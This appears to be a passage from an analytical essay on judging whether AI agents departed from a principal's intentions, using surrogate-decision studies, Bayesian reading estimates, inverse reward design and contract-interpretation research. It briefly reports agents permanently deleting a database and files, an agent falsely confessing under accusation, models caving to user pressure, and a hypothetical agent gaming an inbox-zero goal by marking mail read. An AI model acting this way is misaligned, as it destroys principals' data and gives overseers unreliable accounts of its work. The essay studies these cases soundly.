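Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their earlier review of 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations. Their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than next of kin chosen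 by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

Even 68% can flatter the surrogates, because some choices are easy to guess. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates agreed with patients 96% of the time on whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have beaten the people who knew them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, pₑ:

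κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was lower still in the other three scenarios, and slightly below zero in one of them. A deputy's statement that the manager wouldn't have wanted to lose a client's chart is likewise true but uninformative, since no manager would want that. It is more useful to test whether the deputy can predict the choices on which managers differ.

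The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a person's wishes in advance helps a surrogate predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement from prior discussion. *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on older couples, cites a finding that such talks only made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know. This is worrying because a confident witness who is no more accurate can do more harm than a hesitant one. By contrast, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. Across the studies that paper reviews, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

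Algorithms predict patients' treatment preferences about as well as relatives do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule, based on surveys of Americans, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss adults predicted whether a person would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, and did better than the person's partner.

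Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on a patient's writing to predict what that person would choose. Someone will surely propose the same for deviation claims, training a model on the principal's emails and asking it what she meant. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises an objection that is at least as strong here. If the emails contain evidence of her wishes, the adjudicator can read them in context. If they don't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but at best it will reflect what people in general want. Earp and colleagues, answering other critics, argue that every method of recovering a past wish is uncertain, so each should be judged against the alternatives. That is a fair argument for a patient who can't speak, but a principal in a dispute can usually be questioned, so a model of her would have to do better than a well-run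 interview.

### An interview procedure

Most research on preference elicitation with language models concerns asking users questions before a task. According to *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), one influential framework, Generative Active Task Elicitation, has a model talk with users in free-form language to infer the behaviour they intend. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes simpler instructions for a questioning model, which should ask one short question at a time and offer a few distinct options. The model should record a preference only with the user's words as evidence, and leave out anything on which the user has no strong view.

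Those habits, especially the last, are also useful in an interview after the event. But researchers often test such systems on simulated users. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a model to ask better questions, acknowledges that real people could differ from its simulations. They certainly differ in one way that matters here, because the principal being interviewed has just lost a chart.

The procedure below combines these habits with the findings on memory. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

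1. **Ask before telling, where that is possible.** A company that discovers a doubtful act in its logs can question the principal before she learns the result, as long as the delay doesn't make the damage worse. If she already knows, it can ask about other acts from the same run that she hasn't inspected.
2. **Begin with facts.** Show her the instruction word for word, with whatever was on her screen at the time. Ask what she thought was in the folder and why she wanted it cleared, before asking what the agent should have done.
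3. **Offer close variants of the case.** For each one, she has to decide whether the agent did what she had asked. Change one detail at a time and put the real case among the others.
4. **Include harmless versions of the same act.** They reveal whether she objects to what the agent did or only to what followed.
5. **Record separately whether she had thought about it.** A forced choice produces an answer even from someone who had no preference. After each choice, ask whether the point had occurred to her when she gave the instruction, and make it easy to say no.
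6. **Repeat some of the questions later.** A week afterwards, change their order and wording. If her answers change, give them less weight. If they stay the same, she may be right, or she may have a stable false memory.

The third and fourth steps do most of the work. For the drafts, the variants might look like this:

| Case put to the manager | What it would suggest if she says the agent did *not* do as she asked |
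|---|---|
| It deletes eleven drafts unopened, and nobody ever misses them | She expected it to check first, whatever the result |
| It deletes them unopened, and the only copy of a paragraph she had rejected is gone | She wanted to keep unique material even if it was useless |
| It deletes them unopened, and the client's chart is gone, but a backup turns up within the hour | She objects to the risk as well as the loss |
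| It opens each draft, finds the chart, and asks her about it during an important meeting | She didn't want interruptions, which counts against a duty to ask |
| It moves all eleven to an archive, and the archive fills her storage | She meant "delete" literally |

Her account of the instruction deserves considerable weight if she faults the agent in the first case, because it then doesn't depend on the loss. If she faults the agent only where the chart disappears for good, she is objecting to the outcome. The last two cases matter because they include a drawback to the reading she now favours.

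The principal can see where the questions lead, and she may answer strategically if she wants compensation. Colleagues who give similar instructions and know nothing of the incident can answer the same questions for comparison. Surrogates who make decisions for patients seem to do better under conditions like these. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which surrogates were more accurate when researchers forced a choice and told them to decide as the patient would. But accuracy was also higher in extreme scenarios, so the adjudicator should expect less accuracy on the close variants that decide most disputes.

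An answer that goes against the principal's interest is stronger evidence than one that supports her claim. Neither hindsight nor the hope of compensation would explain the manager's admission that she would have been happy with the deletion if the chart had been elsewhere.

### When the user corrects the agent

In many disputes, nobody is interviewed because the conversation already seems to show what the user wanted. She told the agent that it had got something wrong and said what she wanted. Some automated graders of AI assistants infer the user's "true intent" from this kind of later correction, then give it to a model as the standard for judging the first response.

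Suppose a user asks for a table for two on Friday, the agent books one for seven o'clock, and she writes, "No, eight." She may have had eight in mind and forgotten to type it. She may have had no time in mind until she saw seven and realised she would be late. Or a friend may have rung in the meantime to say his train was delayed. Her correction shows what she wanted when she wrote it. A developer who wants more satisfied users can learn from it in all three cases, but it proves that the agent departed from her original intention only in the first, and even then the agent could not have known she wanted eight.

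A principal's correction is stronger evidence when it refers to something the agent already had. For example, a grader can check "I said two rooms" against the original message. A correction is also stronger evidence if the principal sends it immediately, before anything has gone wrong, than if it comes with a complaint. Graders should at least be able to answer that the original message left the matter open.

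### When the user approves the result

A principal's approval may be less reliable evidence than it seems, because an agent can influence how closely its work gets examined, even without trying to deceive anyone. Approval seems safer than complaint because people have little reason to praise an agent that ignored them.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that somebody could install within a week. Half received an assistant's recommendation directly. For the other half, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Two out of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement, and participants could find the fault by comparing the recommendation's text with their brief.

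| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted it unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted it unchanged when it broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People the assistant had questioned felt it understood them better and saw less need to double-check its plans, though they didn't report trusting it more in general. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another part.

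The recommendations that followed questions also fitted people's preferences better, so part of the extra acceptance was probably deserved. Acceptance of faultless recommendations also rose, from 61% to 76%. The errands were invented, and people may take less care over them than over their own money. But the study still gives a good reason not to read approval as consent to everything in the result. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph 92% of the time when they later said they hadn't noticed the fault, compared with 24% when they said they had.

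Suppose the agent looking for a room in Lyon asks whether the user would prefer a quiet street or somewhere near the station. She chooses the quiet street. The agent books a room there for €165, and she replies, "Perfect, thanks." Whether she has ratified the booking is a separate question from what she originally intended. On her original intention, her reply shows that she liked the quiet street, but it is poor evidence that she never meant the €150 limit, unless the agent pointed out that the room cost more. An adjudicator should establish that she noticed what she was approving before relying on her approval.

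### The agent's account of itself

Agents can also be questioned, and they usually answer at length. After PocketOS lost its database, the agent gave it a written "confession". William Baude's agent blamed its own carelessness. Such statements are much weaker evidence than an admission by the only witness to a decision, although they resemble one.

A person explaining a past decision may at least remember making it. A language model produces its explanation from the text available to it at the time, including the instruction, the log, the complaint and the wording of the question. In a new session, it is in the same position as a stranger reading the log. In the original session, it may have some access to its earlier internal states, but nothing ensures that its explanation reflects them. Wu cites research in which even the best models detected concepts planted in their internal states only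 about 20% of the time.

Wu also tried the choice blindness trick on fifteen models. Each model compared two answers, picked one and gave reasons. In the next message, Wu congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Wu then repeated the test with the first message giving only the model's choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also got significantly worse, while six still caught nearly every error. It seems that some models had been recognising their earlier text and had little other knowledge of what they had chosen.

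Pressure had a much larger effect. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. These models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give in less often. Still, the message that prompts an agent's apology is usually much harsher. A user who asks "Why did you ignore my rule?" is asserting that there was a rule, that it covered the act and that the agent ignored it. An agent that accepts this may just be agreeing with an angry user. The PocketOS agent confessed to breaking a rule that didn't literally cover what it had done.

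To test whether an agent's apology is useful evidence, an adjudicator can ask the agent, in a copy of the session, why it did something that the log proves it didn't do. If it apologises for that too, its apology for the disputed act has no value as evidence. The adjudicator can also ask the real question several times, including once neutrally and once with the accusation reversed ("Why were you so cautious?"), to see how much the answer depends on the wording.

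The agent's account can still help the adjudicator search the log. If the agent says it never learned that the backups were on the same volume, the adjudicator can look for a command that would have listed them. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than anything it wrote later, because no complaint could yet have affected it. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its choice, so the adjudicator should check it against the files the agent opened and the commands it ran.

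## Estimating how likely each reading was

After examining the instruction, its context and the testimony, the adjudicator may still find two readings plausible. Rough probabilities show how much more plausible one is than the other, and why, which just calling it "more plausible" does not. They also let anyone who disagrees point to the figure they would change.

Suppose a developer tells her agent, "Clear out the old logs." Logs are files in which software records its activity. She might mean every log more than 30 days old, or all the logs of a billing service that her company retired two weeks ago. The agent adopts the second reading and deletes all the billing service's logs. She complains that she meant the first and needed the logs from the service's last few weeks.

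### Bayes' rule for a reading

Bayes' rule, which gave the weight of an outcome as evidence, can also compare readings:

P(r | w, c) = P(w | r, c) × P(r | c) / Σ [P(w | r′, c) × P(r′ | c)]

- *r* is the reading under consideration, *w* is the wording of the instruction, and *c* is the context the agent had when it acted.
- P(r | c) is the *prior*, the probability that a principal in this context wanted what *r* describes, before anyone considers the wording.
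- P(w | r, c) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a principal who wanted that would have chosen these words.
- Σ adds up the product in brackets for every candidate reading *r′*, so that the final probabilities sum to 1.
- P(r | w, c) is the *posterior*, the probability of the reading once the adjudicator has taken the wording into account.

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
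|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs more than 30 days old | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| All logs of the retired service | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The figures are invented, but each has a reason. The first reading has the higher prior because developers probably clear logs by age more often than by service. Its likelihood is low because someone who wants a 30-day limit will usually mention it, whereas someone thinking about a dead service could easily call its logs "old". The second reading comes out more probable, so the developer hasn't proved that she meant the first.

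If the priors are instead 0.8 and 0.2, the products become 0.16 and 0.12, and the developer's reading is more likely, by 0.57 to 0.43. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether 70% or 80% of developers in her position would be clearing logs by age, yet the verdict depends on it. The adjudicator should report the tipping point, which here is a prior of 0.75, because the wording is three times as likely under the second reading. If nothing in the record puts the prior clearly above that figure, the developer hasn't met her burden of proof.

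Looking for another piece of evidence usually helps more than arguing about the prior. Suppose that an hour before the instruction, the developer told the agent that the billing service had shut down for good. If she was four times as likely to mention this when she had the service's logs in mind, the probability of the second reading rises to 84% with the first pair of priors and 75% with the second, so the verdict no longer depends on which pair is right. The adjudicator must not also use the message to set the prior, because that would count it twice.

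A reading that nobody thought of gets a probability of zero. If the developer might also have meant logs from before last year's move to a new server, both posteriors in the table are too high. The posterior is also an estimate of what she meant, which isn't quite the same as what the agent could reasonably have understood. An agent that acts on a reading with a 43% chance of being right isn't necessarily unreasonable in how it understood the instruction. But when the odds are that close and the deletion is permanent, a competent assistant would ask the developer which logs she meant.

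The likelihood depends heavily on what else the principal could have said. When someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists study this kind of inference in *pragmatics*. It also works for instructions, provided that the alternative would have occurred to the principal. A system administrator who writes "old logs" has passed over more precise phrases that a beginner may not know.

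### A stated objective as evidence of the intended one

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to robots. A robot's designer often states its objective as a *reward function*, a formula that scores each thing the robot might do, and the robot tries to maximise the score. But the designer may leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the stated reward function as evidence of the one the designer intended, and interpret it in the setting she had in mind when she wrote it.

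In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land that has only dirt and grass, where her reward function works well. When the robot later reaches lava, the reward function has no sensible score for it, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight in.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. In slightly simplified notation:

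P(s | t, M) = exp(β × V(s, t, M)) / Z(t, M)

Here *s* is the stated reward function, *t* is a candidate for the true one, and *M* is the setting the designer had in view. V(s, t, M) is how well a robot following *s* would do in that setting, on average, when scored by *t*. The number β expresses how good the designer is at her job. At zero, her choice is random and reveals nothing, and the larger it is, the more reliably she picks the best formula. Z(t, M) adds up exp(β × V) for all the reward functions she could have written, which turns the result into a probability. Bayes' rule then gives

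P(t | s, M) ∝ P(s | t, M) × P(t)

where P(t) is the prior and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose one candidate for what Alice wanted penalises lava heavily and another ignores it. There was no lava in *M*, so every formula she could have written gets the same V under both candidates. The likelihoods are therefore equal, which means her silence about lava is no evidence that she didn't mind it, and the robot can rely only on its prior to choose between the two.

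Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. Their robot sampled reward functions that Alice might have intended and chose a route that did well even under the worst of them. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took her formula literally, even when it had no way to recognise lava as a separate kind of ground. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The other robot had to infer Alice's aims from the classifier's output, which was harder.

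The same reasoning applies to PocketOS's rule against destructive "git commands". Its author was presumably thinking about an agent working on code, where banning all destructive commands would have had much the same effect as banning only the git ones. The wording is therefore weak evidence about which ban the author wanted, and the case against the agent has to rest on the prior, which overwhelmingly favors the broader ban.

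Another version of the experiment involved measures that stop tracking what the designer cares about. Two sensors gave matching readings of the ground in training but different readings on the test map, and the robot headed for a target that both detected. Similarly, a manager may tell an agent to get her unread email down to zero. In every case she has in mind, the count falls because somebody deals with the messages. If the agent marks them all as read, her instruction is poor evidence that she wanted that.

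To use the method in a dispute, the adjudicator has to know which situations the principal had in mind, so it matters what she believed was in a folder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution would make their robot avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, if gold was equally unfamiliar, and they expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. They also treat designers' mistakes as random, although people often make the same mistake repeatedly.

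*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper on the method, makes a more basic assumption when it describes the true reward function as one that the designer "knows implicitly". This is plausible for lava, but less so for a colleague's drafts in a shared folder, where the principal may have no preference to infer.

### Why conduct alone can't reveal what someone wants

If a principal's words are ambiguous, her behaviour alone can't establish what she meant. The developer has cleared logs herself many times, and an adjudicator could study those habits. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this formally, by inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself to determine that function.

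They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Different pairs can produce identical behaviour:

- She wants the logs gone and always picks the action that best serves her aims, so she deletes them.
- She wants the logs kept and always picks the action that most harms her aims, so she deletes them.

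If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* together fit what someone does, so do −*p* and −*R*, where −*p* is the planner that treats every goal as *p* would treat its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. More observation doesn't help, because their proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

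When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often use Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair. The opposite pair needs only a slightly longer program, because the only change is to reverse two signs. Some absurd pairs have among the shortest programs, such as one describing a person who wants nothing and acts as she does for no reason. A realistic description is much longer because it has to specify how much each bias affects her. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

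Nobody seriously thinks the developer wants the opposite of everything she does. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because no amount of observation could establish them. An adjudicator who uses Bayes' rule also makes assumptions of this kind, about what people want (the prior) and how competently they express it (the likelihood).

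These assumptions are safe when the alternative is a developer who sabotages herself, but much less safe when it is inattention. Suppose she received ten reports of deleted logs and never objected. She may have wanted the deletions, or she may have disliked them and not read the reports. Both explanations fit her silence and ordinary human behaviour. To choose between them, the adjudicator needs evidence about the planner, such as whether she opened the reports. Shared assumptions can also differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

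Later papers examine how much ambiguity remains under given assumptions and whether it matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, so even unlimited data can only identify the right group. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same result in the task at hand.

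An adjudicator can apply the same test by checking whether the surviving readings lead to different verdicts:

| What the agent deleted | Logs more than 30 days old | All logs of the retired service |
|---|---|---|
| The retired service's log from two months ago | Permitted | Permitted |
| The retired service's log from three weeks ago | Not permitted | Permitted |
| A running service's log from two months ago | Permitted | Not permitted |
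| A running service's log from yesterday | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The probabilities matter only in the second and third rows. If the agent deleted yesterday's log from a running service, it deviated on either reading, so the adjudicator doesn't need to estimate which was more likely. An agent that can't reach its principal could use the same table and start with the action in the first row, which is safe on either reading.

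### Asking ordinary readers

Measurements could replace the invented figures for the logs. *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that the public do much of contract interpretation instead of judges. A large, representative sample of people would read the disputed words, and the court would adopt the meaning that a majority supports. Disagreements between judges can be expensive. *How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) mentions a California appeal panel that reversed a $93 million judgment because it disagreed with the lower court's interpretation of a contract.

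A survey suits the objective standard because it measures what the words convey to readers. It is less suited to finding out what one principal privately meant. If 70% of readers choose the first meaning of "old logs", the chance that the developer meant it isn't necessarily 70%, since she may not be a typical writer. The sample also matters, since a survey of shoppers in the chicken case wouldn't have shown how poultry traders used the word. For the logs, the sample should be developers who have read the same context as the agent and know nothing about the loss.

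Survey respondents who read "Clear out the old logs" and choose a meaning combine the wording with their own sense of what developers usually want. Their answers therefore estimate the posterior, and multiplying them by a prior would count the prior twice. To estimate the likelihood, the survey should give one group of developers the aim of removing logs more than 30 days old and another group the aim of removing a dead service's logs, then have both write an instruction or pick one from a list. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second chose wording like hers, those would be the figures in the first table.

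The adjudicator has reason to run a survey, because people are bad at imagining how others would read the words. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) tested 120 people in a park and 64 judges at a conference. Each read about an insurance claim that depended on a disputed term. In one story, a ski resort's blasting shook and damaged a neighbour's house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. Participants answered, then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

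| Answer on "earth movement" | Share who gave it | Their average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople: yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| Laypeople: no | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges: yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| Judges: no | 71.0% | 72.5% |

In the table, the judges are estimating how many other judges agreed with them. The remaining participants couldn't decide. Laypeople on both sides thought they were in a comfortable majority, and so did the small minority of judges who answered yes. The judges who answered no estimated accurately, but they could have done so just by assuming, like everyone else, that most people agreed with them. *False consensus bias* is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view. Solan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which telling people about the bias didn't reduce it.

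They tested only two terms, but a much larger study supports their finding. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,380 people and used 46 sets of insurance scenarios. In one disputed case, a policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and the wind drove waves into a house. In such cases, participants overestimated how many others shared their answer by 15.3 percentage points on average. The researchers also wrote versions in which they expected most people to say that the policy didn't cover the loss. Only 72% said so, and the researchers admit that they probably showed some false consensus bias themselves.

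Solan and colleagues advise judges to treat disagreement among courts as evidence that wording is ambiguous. A company can run a similar test with little effort by giving the redacted case file to three engineers and having each write down a reading before they discuss it. If they disagree, an adjudicator who finds the instruction obvious should distrust that impression. Three engineers are too few to estimate what percentage of people would choose each reading, but even one dissenter shows that a competent person could read the instruction differently.

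### Asking language models

Few companies will commission a survey to settle a dispute over a €165 hotel room. A language model can give an immediate answer for almost nothing, and it was trained on far more instructions than any engineer has read. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) applied models to well-known contract cases and argued that models can help courts find the ordinary meaning of words, measure how ambiguous those words are, and estimate how much each piece of outside evidence should count. These are roughly the quantities Bayes' rule requires.

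*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) makes two objections. The first is that the results are unreliable, because small changes to a prompt or a model's settings can reverse its answer. The paper compares such experiments to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The second is that a model's answers may not measure meaning at all. A model's consistent preference for one reading might be unconnected to how people understand the words, just as even a perfectly conducted survey of cereal buyers wouldn't reveal the temperature of the sun.

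In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested both points with 138 of the insurance scenarios from Waldon's study. They put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings that should have made no difference, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the loss. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one wording produced a different verdict from the others.

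That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Some wordings contained awkward double negatives. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only a third of the time. Someone who wanted a particular verdict could keep rewording the question until a model gave it.

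GPT-4's answers also matched those of human readers best, though they explained only 60% of the variation in the human answers. In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of "water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

All these models are several generations old, and the researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. Newer evidence is more favourable. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman, who made the 2024 proposal, took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked laypeople, practising lawyers and models to predict it from the rest of the document. This gave them a correct answer to check against, which critics had said was impossible. Laypeople were right about half the time, lawyers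 59% of the time, and models 88%. Different models, prompted in different ways, kept giving the same answer. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms to favour the opposite side, the predictions changed accordingly, so the models weren't just reproducing standard terms.

Still, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and the rest from the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Their excellent priors are less helpful in a deviation claim, because principals often complain when they wanted something unusual and the agent did the normal thing. A one-line instruction also gives a model much less evidence than a long contract, in which one clause often reveals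 what another must have contained.

Models can also be stable because they share a preference, and this may hide a real ambiguity. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, using the same materials. Where the marking rules were complete, the examiners and models agreed. Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the grader's judgement, two examiners interpreted them one way and the third another, and both interpretations were coherent. Twenty-two of the 26 models gave marks in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed. Only one came close to the third examiner's marks, and it didn't do so consistently.

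An adjudicator who polled those models would see a majority of 22 and might conclude that the other reading was far-fetched, even though one expert in three had adopted it. The models are not independent sources, so adding more of them provides little new evidence. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer, and that most critics have questioned only whether the model can find it. Models may not be good at recognising disagreement either. The one that Waldon and colleagues tested in 2023 couldn't reliably predict how far people would agree about a scenario, although it improved after seeing examples of people's answers.

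Models are probably most useful for proposing readings that the adjudicator has missed and for estimating the likelihoods. In a minute, a model can write a hundred requests that someone might make if they wanted to delete logs more than 30 days old. The adjudicator can count how many resemble "Clear out the old logs", then check a few dozen with real developers. When asking a model how likely each reading is, the adjudicator should put each question in several wordings, use a fresh session each time, reverse the order of the options half the time, and keep every answer. If the developer's reading gets 35% under one wording and 60% under another, the average of about 48% is not a useful measurement, and the developer still has to prove her reading with other evidence.

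## Deciding cases on which the principal had formed no intention

Bayes' rule divides probability among the things a principal might have meant, so it gives a misleading answer if she meant none of them. Suppose a manager tells her agent, "Tidy up the project folder." The agent finds six drafts that a colleague wrote in the spring and permanently deletes them. The manager had never thought about anyone else's drafts. An adjudicator might estimate that 80% of managers would have wanted to keep them, but that doesn't make it 80% likely that she meant to keep them.

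A principal who formed no intention presents a different problem from one whose intention is hard to find. If the manager did have a view about the drafts and has forgotten it, an old message to her colleague might turn up and settle the claim. Until then, the adjudicator decides by the burden of proof. If she never had a view, no message can reveal one. The adjudicator can't base a verdict on her state of mind, and so has to apply a default rule and defend it as fair and workable.

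### A game for the children

A principal's intention can cover things that never crossed her mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example in a note to section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone tells him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The other person then says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when giving the order. The speaker surely need not have, yet he is right about what he meant.

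Similarly, when William Baude asked an agent to renumber pages, he presumably never considered that it might delete his syllabus, but his instruction still ruled that out.

Anyone can say "obviously I didn't mean that" after a loss. One way to check this claim is to ask how the principal would have answered if someone had raised the point when she gave the instruction. A parent asked about gambling would have said no at once, however the question was worded, for reasons the parent already had. The manager might have said, "Hm, is he still using those?" If she would have needed to find something out or weigh one thing against another, she had no answer yet. The answer also depends on context, since a maths teacher about to start a lesson on probability could give the same instruction as the parent and be delighted with the dice.

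### Does earlier use settle a new case?

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument, drawn from Wittgenstein, that threatens this distinction. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone gives you 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125, and not 5, the answer faithful to what you meant.

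Your past answers can't be that fact. The sceptic argues that your inclination to answer in a certain way can't be either, because you are also inclined to make mistakes. If you say that you were following a rule about counting two heaps together, the sceptic asks what you meant by "counting". This argument goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about reward functions, in which the observer sees only behaviour. Kripke's sceptic may inspect everything in your mind and still finds nothing that rules out quus.

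The same argument would apply to the manager. Perhaps she has always used "tidy" to mean "tidy, but destroy whatever colleagues wrote this spring". If nothing about her rules that out, the gambling lesson is no clearer a case than the drafts, and every new situation is one on which the principal had formed no intention.

Kripke's own solution was to stop looking for such a fact about the individual. On his account, we are entitled to say that someone means addition if her answers agree with those of her community. In one of the best-known replies, *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), John McDowell argues that the sceptic wrongly assumes that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, which would require a further interpretation, and so on for ever. Wittgenstein said in section 201 that there is a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation. Someone who has grown up doing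 sums simply hears "68 + 57" as a request for 125. Critics complain that this describes our confidence without explaining what makes it correct, and philosophers still disagree about whether the sceptic can be answered.

An adjudicator doesn't have to resolve that, because Kripke's solution and McDowell's reply both rely on shared practice. If nearly all competent people would apply an instruction in the same way, as they would with a game for children, the instruction covers the case. If they would apply it in different ways, as managers might with a colleague's old drafts, and the principal has no settled habit of her own, the instruction leaves a gap. Gaps are therefore a matter of degree, and some cases will be hard to classify.

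### Where the missing terms come from

Gaps in a principal's instructions are usually nobody's fault. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives people give to AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation, and economists have long thought it practically impossible to write one. People can't imagine every situation, it costs too much to draft terms for all of them, and courts can't verify some of the facts. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People also leave gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a third party decide.

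Incomplete contracts work because people can usually predict how a gap will be filled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human mover would walk around the vase, even if her contract paid by the box and didn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose future work, and she would probably feel ashamed. Her contract has implied terms, which come from courts and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on the same outside sources, since no designer can write down all the terms.

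If that is right, a gap in an instruction doesn't leave the agent free to do as it likes. But a fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough to fill the gap. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case the vase wouldn't matter, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients.

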